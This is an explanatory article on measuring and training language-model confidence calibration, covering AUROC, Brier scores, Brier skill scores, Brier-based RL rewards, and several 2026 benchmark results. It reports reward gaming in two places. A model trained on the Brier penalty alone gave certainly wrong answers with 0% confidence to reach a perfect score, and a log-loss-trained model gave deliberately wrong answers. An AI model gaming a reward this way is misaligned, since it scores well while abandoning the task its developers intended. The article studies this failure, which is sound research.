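Arithmetic is the clearest case where ranking carried over but calibration did not. After training on trivia alone, the model separated arithmetic questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, higher than on trivia itself. Its Brier score was 0.194, more than four times that of the broadly trained version. If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves with equal spread, perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score to about 0.11 or less, so at least 0.08 of it would be calibration error. The trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on other tasks.

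On LAMBADA, both the ranking and the calibration failed. The model gave low probabilities to nearly every passage, including those it could complete, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every passage.

The improvements on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python came from training on those same tasks, so they don't show that P(IK) generalizes. GSM8K is a better test because neither version was trained on it. Broad training improved both AUROC and the Brier score on GSM8K, but also turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

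P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on questions only it could answer than on questions only the other could answer.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

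Developers now teach many language models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ as well, and subtract its Brier penalty:

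$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, as with the rain forecasts. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (p-q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, its probability of being right. If $p$ is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 when $q$ is 0.6 and 0.20 when $q$ is 1. When $q$ equals $p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

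The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being correct loses $p(1-p)$ on average, and it can avoid this loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score to 0.00, the best possible.

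Log loss can cause the same failure even with the correctness term. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would earn more (0) by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model trained this way gave such answers in a guessing game with five options. But on ordinary questions, log loss worked almost as well as the Brier penalty.

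### Results on trained and untrained datasets

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it hadn't trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

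| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Brier | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, confidence from word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same, confidence from a second model (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
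| Same, confidence from a second model (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gives a confidence close to 100% for almost every answer. This confidence can't separate right from wrong answers, and its Brier score equals the model's error rate. The probabilities of the words in the model's answers contain useful information, with the highest AUROC on HotpotQA (0.72), but they are so close to 100% that the Brier score barely improves.

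The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and gave the best AUROC and Brier score on the unfamiliar datasets. Asking the ordinary reward-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, lowering its Brier score on those datasets only from 0.46 to 0.41.

The advantage was smaller when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. On mathematics problems, the second model gave better confidence estimates than the model trained with the Brier term (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67, Brier score 0.15 against 0.17). On unfamiliar datasets, the Brier-trained model had a higher AUROC than the better of the two second models (0.60 against 0.57), but their Brier scores were equal at 0.28.

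### Why raw Brier scores are hard to compare

On CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, the model with the right-or-wrong reward had a Brier score of 0.09, and the one with the Brier term had 0.17. The first model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), but its Brier score was low because it was right 91% of the time and its confidence was nearly 100%. The second model's confidence distinguished them better (AUROC 0.73) but was much too low.

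A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy $a$ gets a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. This is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%, although neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Very low accuracy also makes a good score easy to get. Kadavath and colleagues note that their smallest models got low Brier scores on programming problems because they failed nearly all of them and only needed to put P(True) near zero.

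Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that if two models always state the same confidence $q$, each model's Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, which is linear in its accuracy $a$. At 80% confidence, a model with 90% accuracy scores 0.10 and one with 50% accuracy scores 0.34. They propose three ways of comparing models at equal accuracy, such as giving more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers. The model with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) stayed ahead under all three in only 28% of 120 comparisons of open models.

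Reweighting can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, so these reversals don't always correct a mistake. For example, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 50% makes it appear 40 percentage points overconfident.

### The Brier skill score

A simpler remedy is to compare each model with a constant forecast of its own accuracy. The Brier skill score is

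$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{BS}_{\text{ref}} = a(1-a).$$

The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio that Ferrer and Ramos suggest. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for the constant base-rate forecast and negative for anything worse. In Murphy's decomposition, it equals resolution minus the reliability term, divided by uncertainty.

We can use the published results to calculate the skill of Damani's Brier-trained model on each dataset.

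| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −1.1 |
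| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −1.3 |

On GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, the model ranked its answers fairly well, but its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast. That forecast is a demanding standard because it uses the model's accuracy on each dataset, which nobody knows before the test. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. Given its accuracy on each, errors this large must come mainly from underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the easier dataset, and overconfidence on SimpleQA.

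Skill scores can also distinguish forecasters with nearly equal Brier scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103 and answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and answered 70.5% correctly. Gemini's skill score is about 0.3 and the volunteer's is about 0.5, so the volunteer improved much more on the constant forecast.

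But part of that skill comes from mixing four kinds of question, including some that nobody could be expected to answer. The volunteer's accuracy ranged from 28% on those to 92% on spatial puzzles, so the volunteer could gain skill against a single reference just by recognizing the kind of question. With a separate reference for each kind, the volunteer's skill falls to about 0.3.

The skill score is also unstable when a model is nearly always right. If its confidence is always 95% and it is right 99% of the time, its skill score is −0.16, although its confidence is only 4 percentage points too low.

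Skill should also be read alongside accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a skill of 0. If it deliberately answered half of the questions wrongly with 0% confidence, its skill would rise to 0.82.

Papers also use different references. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the base rate for questions from prediction markets, and *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses the prevalence of the disease. In *FutureSim* (2026), an agent that makes no forecast gets a "Brier skill score" of zero, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the other two papers.

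### Evaluations from 2026

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026) reports AUROC and the Brier score for six models that assign a probability to the option they choose. Each model answered about 1,270 questions.

| Model | AUROC | Brier | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
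| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 0.074 | 877 | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 0.071 | 979 | 2.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 0.096 | 832 | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 0.107 | 1,042 | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 0.134 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 0.173 | 199 | 3.0% |

The models rank in almost the same order by AUROC and by Brier score, but a doctor can't use either measure to judge how far to trust a confident answer. Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, yet Mercury's confident answers were wrong about twice as often as Clef's. Kev 4B is last on both measures but made few confident mistakes, because it was rarely confident.

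The 2022 finding that a model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated also holds for newer models. In the rheumatology study, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a correctness AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331, mostly from overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions, of which it answered 91% correctly. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.920 but averaged 78%, well below its accuracy. The Brier score was 0.132, worse than the 0.083 of a constant forecast, for a skill of −0.6. The confidence the model wrote next to its answers did better, with an AUROC of 0.956 and a skill of about 0.5.

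That AUROC is imprecise because it is based on only nine wrong answers, and better models will give even fewer. The rheumatology study reports a correctness AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers, and some results didn't meet this condition.

More evidence now supports training with a Brier reward. Damani and colleagues found similar benefits with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose Brier score on unfamiliar datasets was 0.17 when trained with the Brier term and 0.28 without it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores as rewards for training models to predict real events. On 965 new questions, the model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, while the one trained with log loss had the lowest ECE.

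Kadavath's finding that larger models are better calibrated needs more qualification. In ConfidenceBench, the larger model in each family had the better Brier score, but this may partly reflect its higher accuracy, as Yang and colleagues warn. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score, 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence.

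It is harder to tell how well commercial models' confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues knew which tasks they had used to train P(IK), but outsiders can't check whether a company's model has already trained on similar medical questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their own questions and kept them private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. The questions could still closely resemble the training data, though, so they aren't necessarily OOD.
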